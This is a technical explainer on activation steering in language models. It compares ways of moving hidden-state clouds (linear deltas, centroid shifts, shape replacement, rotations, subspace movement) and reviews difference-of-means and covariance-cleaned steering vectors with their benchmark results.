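# Steering language models by moving hidden states: linear deltas, centroid shifts, shape replacement and subspace rotation compared

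## Hidden states as clouds of points, and the ways to move them

Activation steering methods change a language model's output by altering its internal state, the numbers it computes while producing that output. They leave the model's weights unchanged and don't require a different prompt. The most common method adds one fixed vector to the internal state. Others rotate the state, multiply it by a matrix, or edit it at several prompt positions at once.

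The hidden states that a model produces under one condition, such as a given instruction or tone of text, form a cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. Under a different condition, they form a different cloud. All four steering methods move one cloud toward the other, but they differ in what they move: each point separately, the middle of the cloud, the arrangement of the points around the middle, or the set of directions in which the points spread.

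### From text to hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan et al., *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and refines it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector.

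A hidden state, or activation, is the model's vector for one token position after a given layer. The model converts the last layer's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then uses those probabilities to select the next token.

A hidden state has the same number of entries at every layer, so it is a point in a space of fixed dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) examines four models of roughly seven billion parameters, each with 32 layers and hidden states of dimension 4,096. In each model, a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 points, one for each token at each layer.

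In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (2024) relies on this when it represents each sentence by the hidden state of its last token alone, and much of the work on steering does the same.

### Activation patching

Comparing recorded states shows where two conditions differ, but not whether the difference affects the output. The usual test for that is activation patching, which Lincroft and colleagues explain with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores its hidden states, then runs the Colosseum prompt for comparison. In a third run, again on the Colosseum prompt, the experimenter replaces the state at one layer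 and one position with the stored one, and the later layers compute from the replacement. If the output shifts toward "Paris", the replaced state was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If the model still answers "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. Experimenters normally repeat this for many layers and positions.

Such a test can detect only the parts of the model that process a difference between the two prompts. In their tutorial *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching into the Colosseum prompt from an Italian version of the same sentence locates the part that tracks the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the part that deals with the landmark.

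Copying a hidden state from a run that shows the wanted behavior into one that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient for the behavior. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the behavior needs two components, for example, damaging either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Steering starts from a run without the behavior, so a success is evidence of sufficiency but doesn't establish necessity.

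The word "source" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In patching tutorials, it is the run that supplies the replacement state. In work on moving clouds, the source state is the one that gets moved, and the target state is where it is supposed to go.

To say how far an intervention gets, researchers often use a ratio called recovery. Let *g* be some measure of behavior, such as the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Then

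recovery = (*g* after the intervention − *g* in the source run) / (*g* in the target run − *g* in the source run).

If the score gap is −4 in the source run, +6 in the target run and +1 after patching, recovery is 5/10, or one half. Zero means patching changed nothing, one means it closed the whole gap between the two runs, and a negative value means it moved the behavior the wrong way. Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, uses this ratio and interprets values slightly above one as overshoot.

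### Many inputs, or many tokens of one input

A sample cloud consists of the hidden states of many inputs, all taken at the same position or averaged over positions. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) give a model each of 1,920 short stories twice, once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?", and record the state at the last token of each prompt. This yields two clouds of 1,920 points at each layer, with one point per story in each cloud.

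A token cloud comes from a single prompt. Kobrosly writes prompts that contain a grid of YES and NO marks and collects the hidden states at selected marks. A second prompt with the same grid but different marks gives a second cloud, and each point in one cloud corresponds to the point at the same position in the other.

Both kinds of cloud have a centroid, which is the mean of the points, and a centered shape, which is what remains after subtracting the centroid from every point. These hold different information in the two kinds. In a sample cloud, the centroid holds whatever the condition contributes to all inputs alike. Under the emotion question, that would include anything that marks the task as naming an emotion, since this is the same for all 1,920 stories. The centered shape holds the differences between stories, such as whether sad ones lie close together and far from joyful ones.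 In a token cloud, the centroid holds what the chosen tokens of one prompt have in common, such as being marks in a grid, and perhaps the overall proportion of YES to NO. The shape has to hold which particular marks are YES. So finding that the centroid carries an effect in one kind of cloud is no reason to expect the same in the other.

Viswanathan and colleagues make a similar distinction for intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions a cloud really fills. It mostly reflects how varied the texts are when computed over the last tokens of many prompts, but it reflects how coherent the text is when computed over all the tokens of one prompt.

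Each point in a sample cloud comes from a separate run of the model on a different input, so the whole cloud exists only in the experimenter's records. The points of a token cloud are all present in a single run, where attention in later layers can relate them to one another. To reshape a sample cloud, an experimenter has to give each of many runs its own correction, whereas reshaping a token cloud rearranges the hidden states within one run.

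### Five ways to move two points

Two points in a plane, *a* and *b*, are enough to show how the interventions differ. They may represent two stories or two tokens, since the arithmetic is the same. Under the source condition, *a* is at (2, 0) and *b* is at (0, 0), so the centroid is (1, 0). Under the target condition, *a* is at (1, 5) and *b* is at (1, 1), so the centroid is (1, 3). Centering subtracts each condition's centroid from its points. The centered source points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which lie side by side. The centered target points are (0, 2) and (0, −2), which lie one above the other and twice as far apart.

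In the formulas below, xᵢ is a source point, yᵢ is its matching target point, and x̄ and ȳ are the source and target centroids.

| Intervention | Formula | *a* lands at | *b* lands at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear delta, in full | xᵢ + (yᵢ − xᵢ) | (1, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Centroid shift | xᵢ + (ȳ − x̄) | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Shape replacement | x̄ + (yᵢ − ȳ) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Procrustes rotation | x̄ + (xᵢ − x̄)Q | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
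| Subspace movement, keeping each point's place along the line | turn the span of the centered points | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

**Linear delta.** Each point gets its own difference vector: (−1, 5) for *a* and (1, 1) for *b*. Multiplying the difference by a fraction α between 0 and 1 moves the point part of the way to its target. At α = 1 every point reaches its target exactly, so the full linear delta is equivalent to patching in the target state. The method assumes only that the chosen layer and positions carry the information. However, the experimenter must already have the target state of every point, so the method cannot steer a new input whose target state nobody has recorded. It is mainly used as a reference for methods that need fewer recorded target states.

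**Centroid shift.** Both points move by the same vector, (0, 3), so they stay side by side and two units apart. This method assumes that the condition amounts to the same offset for every point and that the differences between points can stay as they are. The formula uses only the means, so it doesn't require knowing which source point corresponds to which target point.

**Shape replacement** keeps the centroid at (1, 0) and gives the points the target's arrangement around it. It relies on the opposite assumption, that the information lies in how the points differ from one another and the location of the group as a whole doesn't matter. It also requires matching each point to its counterpart in the target cloud. If the target labels were swapped, *a* would land at (1, −2) and *b* at (1, 2), although the set of occupied positions would be the same.

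**Procrustes rotation.** Procrustes analysis, as *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) defines it, finds the translation, scaling and rotation that bring two matched sets of points as close together as possible. It requires the same number of points in each set. Steering uses only the rotation, given by the distance-preserving matrix Q that brings the centered source points closest to the centered target points. Q may include a reflection. Cheng and Kriegeskorte compute Q in the standard way. They multiply the transposed matrix of centered source points by the matrix of centered target points, factor the product into UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition, and set Q = UVᵀ.

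In the example, Q can be a quarter turn. This puts one point above the other, as in the target pair, but the points are still two units apart, while the target points are four apart. A reflection that swaps the two axes would put the points in the same places, because two points on a line don't determine how Q acts at right angles to that line. This is a problem in high dimensions, where a small cloud leaves most of Q undetermined.

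A rotation preserves every distance within the cloud, so it cannot separate points that coincide. It can only turn existing differences into other directions. Steering by rotation therefore assumes that the useful differences are already in the cloud. Turning them can change the output because the later layers have fixed weights and respond more to some directions than to others. The center of rotation also matters. A quarter turn about the origin instead of the centroid would send *a* to (0, 2) and leave *b* at (0, 0), which would also move the centroid.

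**Subspace movement.** The centered source points span the horizontal axis, and the centered target points span the vertical axis. We can move these lines themselves by treating them as points on the Grassmann manifold. *Elastic Functional Coding of Riemannian Trajectories* (2016) defines each point on this manifold as a *k*-dimensional subspace through the origin. Each subspace has exactly one projection matrix. The matrix for the horizontal axis has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the matrix for the vertical axis has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). A path on the manifold leads from one axis to the other through intermediate subspaces, and its halfway point is the diagonal at 45 degrees.

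A subspace does not determine where the points lie within it, so the method also needs a rule for rebuilding the cloud. If each point keeps its distance and its side along the line as it turns, *a* and *b* can end where the quarter turn put them. But the line would also be vertical with *a* below and *b* above. Moving the subspace therefore assumes that the directions in which a cloud varies matter more than the exact position of each point. Kobrosly's experiments move an eight-dimensional subspace and then reconstruct the token cloud.

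The path a hidden state takes can matter as well as its endpoint. Suppose a state moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), measured from the cloud's center. Halfway along a straight line, it is at (0.5, 0.5), only 0.71 from the center, whereas a 45-degree rotation keeps it at a distance of 1. Moving the states in straight lines therefore shrinks the cloud along the way, which matters when the states lie along a curve.

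### One vector for all, or one for each

Most practical steering methods developed from the centroid shift. In the notation of *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the model's state x becomes x + αd, where d is a steering vector and α sets its strength. A common choice for d is the difference of means, which is the average state over prompts that express a concept minus the average over prompts that do not. The same vector is added for every new input.

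When the data come in pairs, one can also compute a difference for each pair and average those. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that this gives the same vector as subtracting the means. In the example, the two deltas (−1, 5) and (1, 1) average to (0, 3), which is also (1, 3) minus (1, 0). Adding this vector to every point shifts the average correctly but can still be wrong for every individual point, as it is here. Point *b* needs to move by (1, 1), a distance of about 1.4, but the common vector moves it three units straight up, more than twice as far and in a somewhat different direction. For *a*, the common vector is closer to the right direction but too short.

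Braun traces the idea of steering with a single vector to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent many features as directions in the space of hidden states. Braun considers the weak form of the hypothesis, which covers some features, well supported, and the strong form, which covers all or nearly all, almost certainly false for language models. Even when a feature has a direction, steering with a single vector has further requirements. The direction should be the same in every context, so that one vector works for all inputs. Moving further along it should express the feature more strongly, so that α controls the strength. The direction should also be at right angles to those of other features, since otherwise steering changes them too.

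Some methods use more than one steering vector but fewer than one per point. *IDEEA* (2026) groups the recorded states of each condition into the same number of clusters and pairs the clusters across conditions, giving each pair its own steering direction. For a new input, it can use the direction of the nearest cluster or the one best aligned with the current state. If each direction joins the centers of a pair, one cluster per condition gives the difference of means, and one cluster per input gives the linear deltas.

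An intervention can move points differently without storing anything about each one. A rotation applies the same matrix Q to every point, yet in the example it moves *a* by (−1, 1) and *b* by (1, −1). Cheng and Kriegeskorte call any map global if its parameters do not depend on the input, even if it moves points differently.

### Splitting the delta into a mean part and a shape part

The full delta contains the centroid shift and the shape replacement, and nothing else. For each point,

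yᵢ − xᵢ = (ȳ − x̄) + [(yᵢ − ȳ) − (xᵢ − x̄)].

The first term on the right is the same for all points. The bracketed term is the change in a point's position relative to its centroid. For *a*, this gives (−1, 5) = (0, 3) + (−1, 2), and for *b*, (1, 1) = (0, 3) + (1, −2).

The squared lengths also add up, provided we sum over the whole cloud. The two deltas have squared lengths 26 and 2, which total 28. The mean part contributes 9 per point and the shape part contributes 5 per point, so their totals are 18 and 10, which also sum to 28.

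This holds for any numbers. Squaring a sum of two vectors produces a cross term, twice their dot product, which here is +12 for *a* and −12 for *b*. The cross terms always cancel in the total because changes relative to a centroid sum to zero. For a single point the cross term can remain, so *a* alone gives 9 + 5 + 12 = 26 rather than 14.

The mean part and the shape part together make up the entire difference between the clouds, so an experimenter can apply either one alone or both. If only the mean part changes the behavior, the later layers used information in the common offset. The opposite result suggests that they used the relations among the points.

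In the example, the mean part accounts for 18/28, or 64 percent, of the squared distance, but squared distance measures how far the states moved, not how much the movement affects the output. That effect also depends on how sensitive the later layers are to the direction of the shift, so a small shift can change the answer and a large one can do nothing. The later layers are also nonlinear, so the separate effects of the two vectors on behavior may not add up to the effect of their sum.

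### From translation to nonlinear maps

Global maps can be ordered from rigid to flexible. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fit such maps to the effects of real prompts and arrange them in five classes. In the table, p and q are fixed vectors, s is a positive number, Q is a rotation or reflection, S is a diagonal matrix with one scaling factor per axis, M is any matrix, and *f* is any function that a chosen neural network can represent.

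| Class | Map | Freedom it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + q | moving the centroid |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | q + s(x − p)Q | turning the cloud and resizing it evenly |
| Axis-wise scaling | q + (x − p)QS | stretching each axis by its own factor after the turn |
| Affine map | q + (x − p)M | mixing dimensions freely, which includes shearing |
| Nonlinear map | q + *f*(x − p) | bending, or treating different regions differently |

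Each class in the table contains the one above it. For example, setting Q to the identity and s to 1 leaves only a translation, and giving every axis the same factor turns axis-wise scaling into uniform scaling.

In the running example, translation leaves 10 of the original 28 units of squared distance. Adding the quarter turn reduces this to 2, and doubling the size removes the rest. Two points never need more than this, because some combination of moving, turning and resizing takes any pair to any other pair. A third point may need more. Suppose it is at (1, 1) in the source cloud. The map that fits *a* and *b*, a quarter turn with doubling, sends it to (−1, 3). If its true target is (0, 3), the map has to stretch by a factor of 2 in one direction and leave the other unchanged, which calls for axis-wise scaling. If the target is (0, 4), no turn followed by stretching along the axes fits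 all three points, and the fit requires the shear of an affine map. Three points that do not lie on one line determine an affine map of the plane. If a fourth point's target differs from where this map sends it, fitting all four calls for a nonlinear map.

Braun describes the choice of how flexible to make a map as a trade-off between two kinds of error. A map that is too simple cannot represent the true change, however much data there is. A map that is too flexible can fit the recorded examples in many different ways, most of which fail on new inputs. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a translation has 4,096 free parameters, while the matrix of an affine map has almost 17 million. An affine map can perfectly fit any set of up to 4,097 matched points, provided that no starting point is an affine combination of the others. An eight-by-eight grid has only 64 marks, so under that condition a perfect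 fit to them is guaranteed in advance and gives no information about the model. Comparing the classes of map therefore requires points that were not used for fitting.

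## Adding a difference of means to control style, emotion and truthfulness

A translation, the map behind most practical steering, costs only one addition per token when the model runs.

### The additive recipe

Suppose we want a model to write angrily. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Collect texts that express anger and texts that do not.
2. Run the model on all of them and record its hidden states at one layer, either at the last token of each text or averaged over its tokens.
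3. Take the difference of means, angry texts minus the others.
4. Divide the resulting vector by its own length and multiply it by a strength α.
5. While the model writes, add the scaled vector to the hidden state of every token at that layer.

The recipe does not specify the layer or the strength, and both matter a great deal. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) searches layers from about a quarter to four fifths of the way through the model. It normally discards any direction that changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount.

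Hidden states also differ in length between layers and between models, so adding a vector of a given length can have a negligible effect in one and an overwhelming effect in another. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) therefore scale the added vector to the length of each token's hidden state **h**. The new state is **h** + α‖**h**‖**v̂**, where **v̂** is the steering vector at unit length and α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as **h**. Every state moves in the same direction, but longer states move further, so this is a pure centroid shift only if all the states are equally long.

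In one of their examples, they asked Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, for a short story about someone sorting laundry into lights and darks. A second model rated the anger in the unsteered story at 5 out of 100. When they added the difference of means for anger, the story was still about laundry, but the dark clothes "screamed in the spin cycle", and the rating was 75.

### From one pair of words to an average

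Activation Addition, from 2023, builds its vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". The difference contains everything that distinguishes the two words, including features unrelated to affection. Contrastive Activation Addition, published the following year, averages over many contrasting pairs, so the quirks of individual examples tend to cancel out. Most later comparisons use it as the standard difference-of-means method.

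Both methods need an opposite, and many targets don't have one. It is hard to say what the opposite of a fantasy story would be. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, subtract the average over a sample of general training text instead. They write each hidden state from the target texts as

xᵢ = αᵢ**f** + **b** + **v**ᵢ,

where **f** is the direction of the wanted behavior, αᵢ is how strongly text *i* expresses it, **b** is an offset that all the model's hidden states share, and **v**ᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that text. Averaging over many texts makes the **v**ᵢ cancel but leaves **b** in place. Since **b** is large, steering with the raw average mostly pushes the model along an offset that has nothing to do with the target. The average over general text is approximately **b**, so subtracting it leaves **f**.

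The offset is easy to see if the vocabulary is ranked by how well each token lines up with a vector. In GPT-2 XL, the raw averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all gave the same top five tokens, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". Jorgensen and colleagues also added vectors to GPT-J-6B for six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Centring raised accuracy from 29.2 to 45.7 percent at the best layer, but it did not help at every layer.

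An ordinary difference of means removes **b**, because both groups contain it, but keeps any accidental differences between the groups. If the angry texts are mostly about traffic and the calm ones mostly about gardening, the vector will partly encode traffic, and steering with it will make the output more about traffic as well as angrier.

### Using the other concepts to clean the vector

Contrastive Covariance Steering (Xenos and colleagues) is meant to remove such confounds without anyone having to specify them. It requires several classes of text, such as one for each of seven emotions, and uses the other classes to estimate which variation is unrelated to the target.

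It first computes the mean hidden state **μ**_c of each class *c*, then averages these means to get the grand mean **μ**_G, which serves as the reference point. Each class counts equally, however many texts it has. The target's displacement is **δ**_t = **μ**_t − **μ**_G. The anger vector therefore runs from the average of all the classes to anger, whereas an ordinary difference of means would start from one neutral class.

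The method then measures how far each class extends in every direction. Subtracting the grand mean from all the states and averaging the product of each centered state with its own transpose gives a scatter matrix,

**S**_c = **Σ**_c + **δ**_c**δ**_cᵀ.

**Σ**_c is the covariance within the class. For a unit vector **w**, **w**ᵀ**S**_c**w** is the mean squared distance of the class's points from the grand mean, measured along **w**. It is large if the class is spread out along **w** or if the class mean is far from the grand mean in that direction.

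The scatter matrices combine into

**A**_t = **S**_t − *r* × (the average of **S**_c over the other classes),

where *r* sets the weight of the subtraction. The method looks for *k* perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix **W**, that make the trace of **W**ᵀ**A**_t**W** as large as possible. The trace adds up, over the chosen directions, the target's scatter minus *r* times the average scatter of the others. The solution is the *k* eigenvectors of **A**_t with the largest eigenvalues, so it takes one standard matrix calculation and no training.

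Finally, the method projects the displacement onto these directions:

**v**_t = **WW**ᵀ**δ**_t.

An example in two dimensions shows what the projection does. The first coordinate carries the concept and the second carries the topic. The target class has its mean at (2, 2), with variance 1 along both axes. Two other classes each have their mean at (−1, −1), with variance 1 along the concept axis and 9 along the topic axis. The grand mean is then (0, 0), and the displacement is (2, 2), which has equal concept and topic components.

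The target's scatter matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and each of the others has rows (2, 1) and (1, 10). With *r* = 1, **A**_t has rows (3, 3) and (3, −5). Its largest eigenvalue is 4, in the direction (3, 1), and projecting (2, 2) onto that direction gives (2.4, 0.8). The topic component was equal to the concept component and is now a third of it. With *r* = 3, the result is about (2.08, 0.09), so the topic component has almost disappeared. The calculation used class labels but no topic labels. *k* must be smaller than the number of dimensions, because with *k* = 2 the projection would keep the whole plane and change nothing.

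The method uses covariance only to choose the direction. When the model runs, it adds **v**_t at one layer, as in the recipe above, and doesn't adjust the spread of the states to match the target's. Its results can therefore show whether a better translation is enough, but not what a change of shape could add.

### An experiment with a planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested the cleaning step by deliberately creating a confound. They measured the result with the scoring system from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that gives the model an everyday instruction and a concept to work into its answer. The concept, such as dog training, may be unrelated to the instruction. A judge model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contains the concept, relates to the instruction, and is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings. Ratings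 of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any 0 makes the whole score 0, so a steered text gets no credit for mentioning dogs in every sentence if it has become gibberish.

For ten AxBench concepts, the experimenters sorted the training instructions into five topics and built two sets of the same size. One set kept the natural mix of topics, while in the other about 90 percent of the examples came from a single topic.

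Without projection, the displacement from the grand mean scored 0.565 on the balanced set and 0.306 on the skewed set, a loss of 46 percent. On the skewed set, its cosine with the planted topic direction was 0.849, where 1 would mean the same direction, so the vector had become mostly a topic vector. Projection reduced the cosine to 0.071 and raised the score to 0.543, which is 88 percent of the projected method's score on balanced data. As an upper reference, the experimenters used the true topic labels to delete the topic direction, which gave 0.583. Projection without those labels recovered about 86 percent of the difference between the unprojected score and this reference.

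This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the cosine and the quality of the text changed together after a known manipulation. However, the method can filter only confounds that appear in the comparison classes. Topic is one of these, because the other classes also vary in topic, so their scatter is large along the topic direction and the subtraction removes it. If all the angry examples were in capital letters and no other class was, the target's scatter would be large along that direction and the others' small, so the formula would keep it.

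There don't need to be many of those classes. In a separate test on 20 concepts, the score was 0.811 with ten extra comparison concepts and 0.814 with 20, and it declined with 50.

### Three models and four benchmarks

The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The AxBench test covered 50 concepts, with ten instructions each. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score is the percentage of true answers times the percentage of informative ones, divided by 100. The personality benchmark covers the Big Five traits, such as extraversion. The emotion benchmark uses 55 neutral writing tasks and seven target emotions. On the personality and emotion benchmarks, a method's score is the strongest expression it reached, on a scale of 0 to 100, while fluency and adherence to the task both stayed above 85.

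One baseline is the plain difference of means. Two others, RepE and PCA, take their direction from the main axes of variation in the target states, while SEA keeps directions associated with the target and discards those associated with the reference. Linear-AcT stretches and shifts each coordinate to match the target distribution, and Angular Steering rotates the state within a fixed plane. The table gives results for Gemma on all four benchmarks, then personality scores for the other two models and emotion scores for Qwen.

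| Method | Gemma, TruthfulQA | Gemma, AxBench | Gemma, personality | Gemma, emotion | Llama, personality | Qwen, personality | Qwen, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 | 66.9 | 67.7 | 19.7 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 77.2 | 61.9 |
| RepE | 79.9 | 0.44 | 75.8 | 78.4 | 68.8 | 71.8 | 60.7 |
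| PCA | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 63.1 |
| SEA | 79.7 | 0.24 | 61.7 | 24.8 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 20.9 |
| Linear-AcT (transport) | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 | 82.9 | 81.6 | 50.9 |
| Angular Steering (rotation) | 82.1 | 0.25 | 62.8 | 27.2 | 68.2 | 70.2 | 22.3 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 83.1 | 86.3 | 80.1 |

Contrastive Covariance Steering beat every other steering method in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On AxBench it scored 0.28 to 0.32 points above the strongest baseline and 0.36 to 0.47 above the plain difference of means. On emotion it led the next-best method by 13 to 27 percent. On TruthfulQA it raised Llama's score from 51.8 without steering to 80.3. Part of a TruthfulQA gain can come from informativeness alone. When asked who really collects baby teeth left under a pillow, the unsteered Qwen model replied that it had no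 comment, which counts as true but uninformative, while the steered model explained that the tooth fairy is a myth.

The personality results are much closer. On Llama, the score of 83.1 is too close to the transport method's 82.9 to rank the two. Linear-AcT also edits several layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching spread. Angular Steering barely changed the emotion scores.

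Both parts of the method contribute. On AxBench, adding the projection to a plain difference of means raised the score by 0.28 to 0.36 points, and adding it to the displacement from the grand mean raised it by 0.17 to 0.19. But subtracting the other classes is not always needed. In five of the 21 combinations of model and emotion, the selected value of *r* was zero, which turns the subtraction off. The projection then keeps only the directions in which the target states lie farthest from the grand mean, so any benefit must come from dropping the minor directions.

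The absolute scores are somewhat optimistic because Xenos and colleagues chose the strength by its score on the same outputs that they report, although they used cross-validation to choose *k* and *r*. They chose the strength this way for every method, so it affects the ranking less than the scores themselves. With *k* fixed at 32 and *r* at 1 throughout, their method still beat all the baselines in 10 of the 12 cases.

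The choice of quality threshold has a larger effect. Without any minimum for fluency or relevance, the method's AxBench score was on average 404 percent above the unsteered score, compared with 198 percent for the best baseline. When the experimenters required ratings of at least 1.5 out of 2, the figures were 184 and 138 percent, on the 32 concepts for which every method qualified. At 1.6, with only 11 concepts left, they were 91 and 87 percent. On personality, raising the threshold from 85 to 90 moved the transport method ahead, at 25 percent above unsteered against 17, although its average no longer included one trait on Gemma. The cleaned vector's advantage is therefore largest where some loss of quality is acceptable, and small or uncertain where the text has to stay nearly flawless.

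Twenty-three people rated 296 answers on ten concepts without knowing which method had produced each one, and their ratings put the five methods in the same order as the judge model did. Contrastive Covariance Steering scored 1.01 with both the raters and the judge, against 0.50 and 0.66 for the transport method in second place. It beat each alternative on 58 to 67 percent of the instructions, mainly because the concept was more strongly present in its answers. The study supports the order of the methods better than the score of any single answer. Most answers had only one rater (the average was 1.39), and when several people rated the same answer, they gave the same concept rating only 55 percent of the time. The human and automatic fluency ratings correlated at just 0.19, partly because the raters gave 77 percent of the answers the top mark.

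Xenos and colleagues also steered Qwen through conversations of 20 turns. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93 percent at the start to 80 percent at the end. With the plain difference of means, it fell from 36 to 10 percent as the model got stuck repeating itself. With a system prompt, an instruction that stays in force throughout the conversation, it fell from 91 to 71 percent. The prompted replies stayed fluent but mentioned the concept less often, whereas the steered replies kept the concept and lost some fluency. The experimenters measured whether replies answered the user only on the first turn, so the steered model's lead at the end may include replies that did not.

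### Prompting on AxBench

Prompting still works best on AxBench. It scored 0.97 on Llama, 1.05 on Qwen and 1.03 on Gemma, while the cleaned steering vector scored 0.78 on Llama and 0.84 on Gemma. The gap was far wider in the original benchmark, where Wu and colleagues reported 0.894 for prompting and 0.239 for the difference of means. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because the later study used a different judge and tuned the steering strength separately for each concept.

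Wu and colleagues' best-known result is that steering with directions from sparse autoencoders scored only 0.165. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, ideally with one concept per direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, trace much of the low score to poor labels. They labelled each direction by comparing when it was active with users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each one. For several of the sites, the scores came close to those of LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, but prompting still scored higher.

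Prompting's lead on AxBench is not surprising, because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and a short sentence can fully convey an instruction like "include dog training". Jørgensen and Hansen call steering by such directions "controlled damage" to the model. They also found that the judge makes mistakes, giving some texts on the right topic a concept rating of 0. On personality, emotion and TruthfulQA, the cleaned vector beat prompting on all three models. But the prompt there was a short instruction, whereas Wu and colleagues had a language model write the AxBench prompts. A more elaborate prompt might have done better on those benchmarks too.

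### Why one vector works unevenly across inputs

Average scores hide large differences between concepts and between inputs. For the plain difference of means on Llama, 16 of the 50 AxBench concepts, including fishing and dog training, had a best strength of 0.1, the lowest above zero. Stronger steering did not help with these concepts. With the cleaned vector, only punctuation marks had a best strength that low. Siu and colleagues also found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behavior when they tested five steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A poor combination could severely disturb behaviors outside the target, including sycophancy and commonsense morality.

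Even with a good vector for a single concept, some inputs respond sooner than others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a geometric reason. Each input has its own ideal direction, from its current hidden state to one that expresses the concept in fluent text. The hypothesis takes this direction, the input's linear delta, as the axis of a cylinder. A vector averaged over other inputs usually points somewhat away from the axis, so it has one component along the axis and another perpendicular to it.

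The earlier example shows how much this can vary. The deltas were (−1, 5) for *a* and (1, 1) for *b*, and the common vector was (0, 3). For *a*, the part of the common vector along the delta has length 2.9, and the part perpendicular to it has length 0.6. For *b*, the two parts are (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), which are equally long, so half of the common vector's squared length is perpendicular to the direction *b* should move.

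According to the hypothesis, the part of a push along the axis moves the output steadily toward the concept, and the part across it can help or hinder, depending on its direction. Gao and colleagues reduce the many perpendicular directions to a plane, with one direction taken from the target concept and the other from the main perpendicular variation of all the remaining concepts. They call a region of this plane sensitive if the target concept contributes more to a push in that direction than the other concepts together. A push toward a sensitive region makes the concept appear early, while in other regions it appears late or not at all.

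They also argue that one cannot tell from the delta which regions are sensitive. A model represents more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, so concept directions must overlap, and different mixtures of concepts can produce the same delta. For example, in a plane with concept directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the delta (0.6, 0.8) could be one unit of the third concept, or 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second. The same push could therefore act on different mixtures of concepts in two inputs with identical deltas.

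Gao and colleagues tested consequences of this hypothesis on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, using 100 concepts. In one experiment, they gradually removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each input's axis. When they kept that part, both the concept and corrupted text appeared at lower strengths. The output was most stable when they removed it entirely. This fits the hypothesis, but removing the perpendicular part also shortens the vector, and almost any theory would predict that a shorter vector needs a higher strength to produce either effect. A delta measured on one input is also noisy, so some of the part perpendicular to it may be real concept signal that averaging over many inputs had recovered.

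In a second test, they measured the angle between the steering vector and each delta and related it to how easily the concept could be induced. When they varied the exponents in their formula, the correlation had a single peak, as predicted. They searched for the exponents that gave the highest correlation, so the formula had considerable freedom to fit the data.

Gao and colleagues tested the role of the perpendicular direction more directly by mapping the region around individual inputs. They optimized steering vectors of different lengths for one input, took the main direction of these vectors as the cylinder's axis and the next two as the plane, and measured how strongly each position favored the target sentence. Some sides of the cylinder consistently favored it at different distances along the axis. This is the best evidence that the perpendicular direction matters for a given input,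 although the shape of the regions varied between inputs.

The claim that these regions are unpredictable rests partly on a null result. Across pairs of inputs, Gao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.034, indistinguishable from zero, between the similarity of the two deltas and the difference in the strength at which the concept first appeared. Similar deltas therefore did not predict similar responses in this test, but noise in the measured strengths could produce the same result. The mathematical argument also covers only predictions made from the delta and the steering vector. A predictor with access to the whole hidden state might do better.

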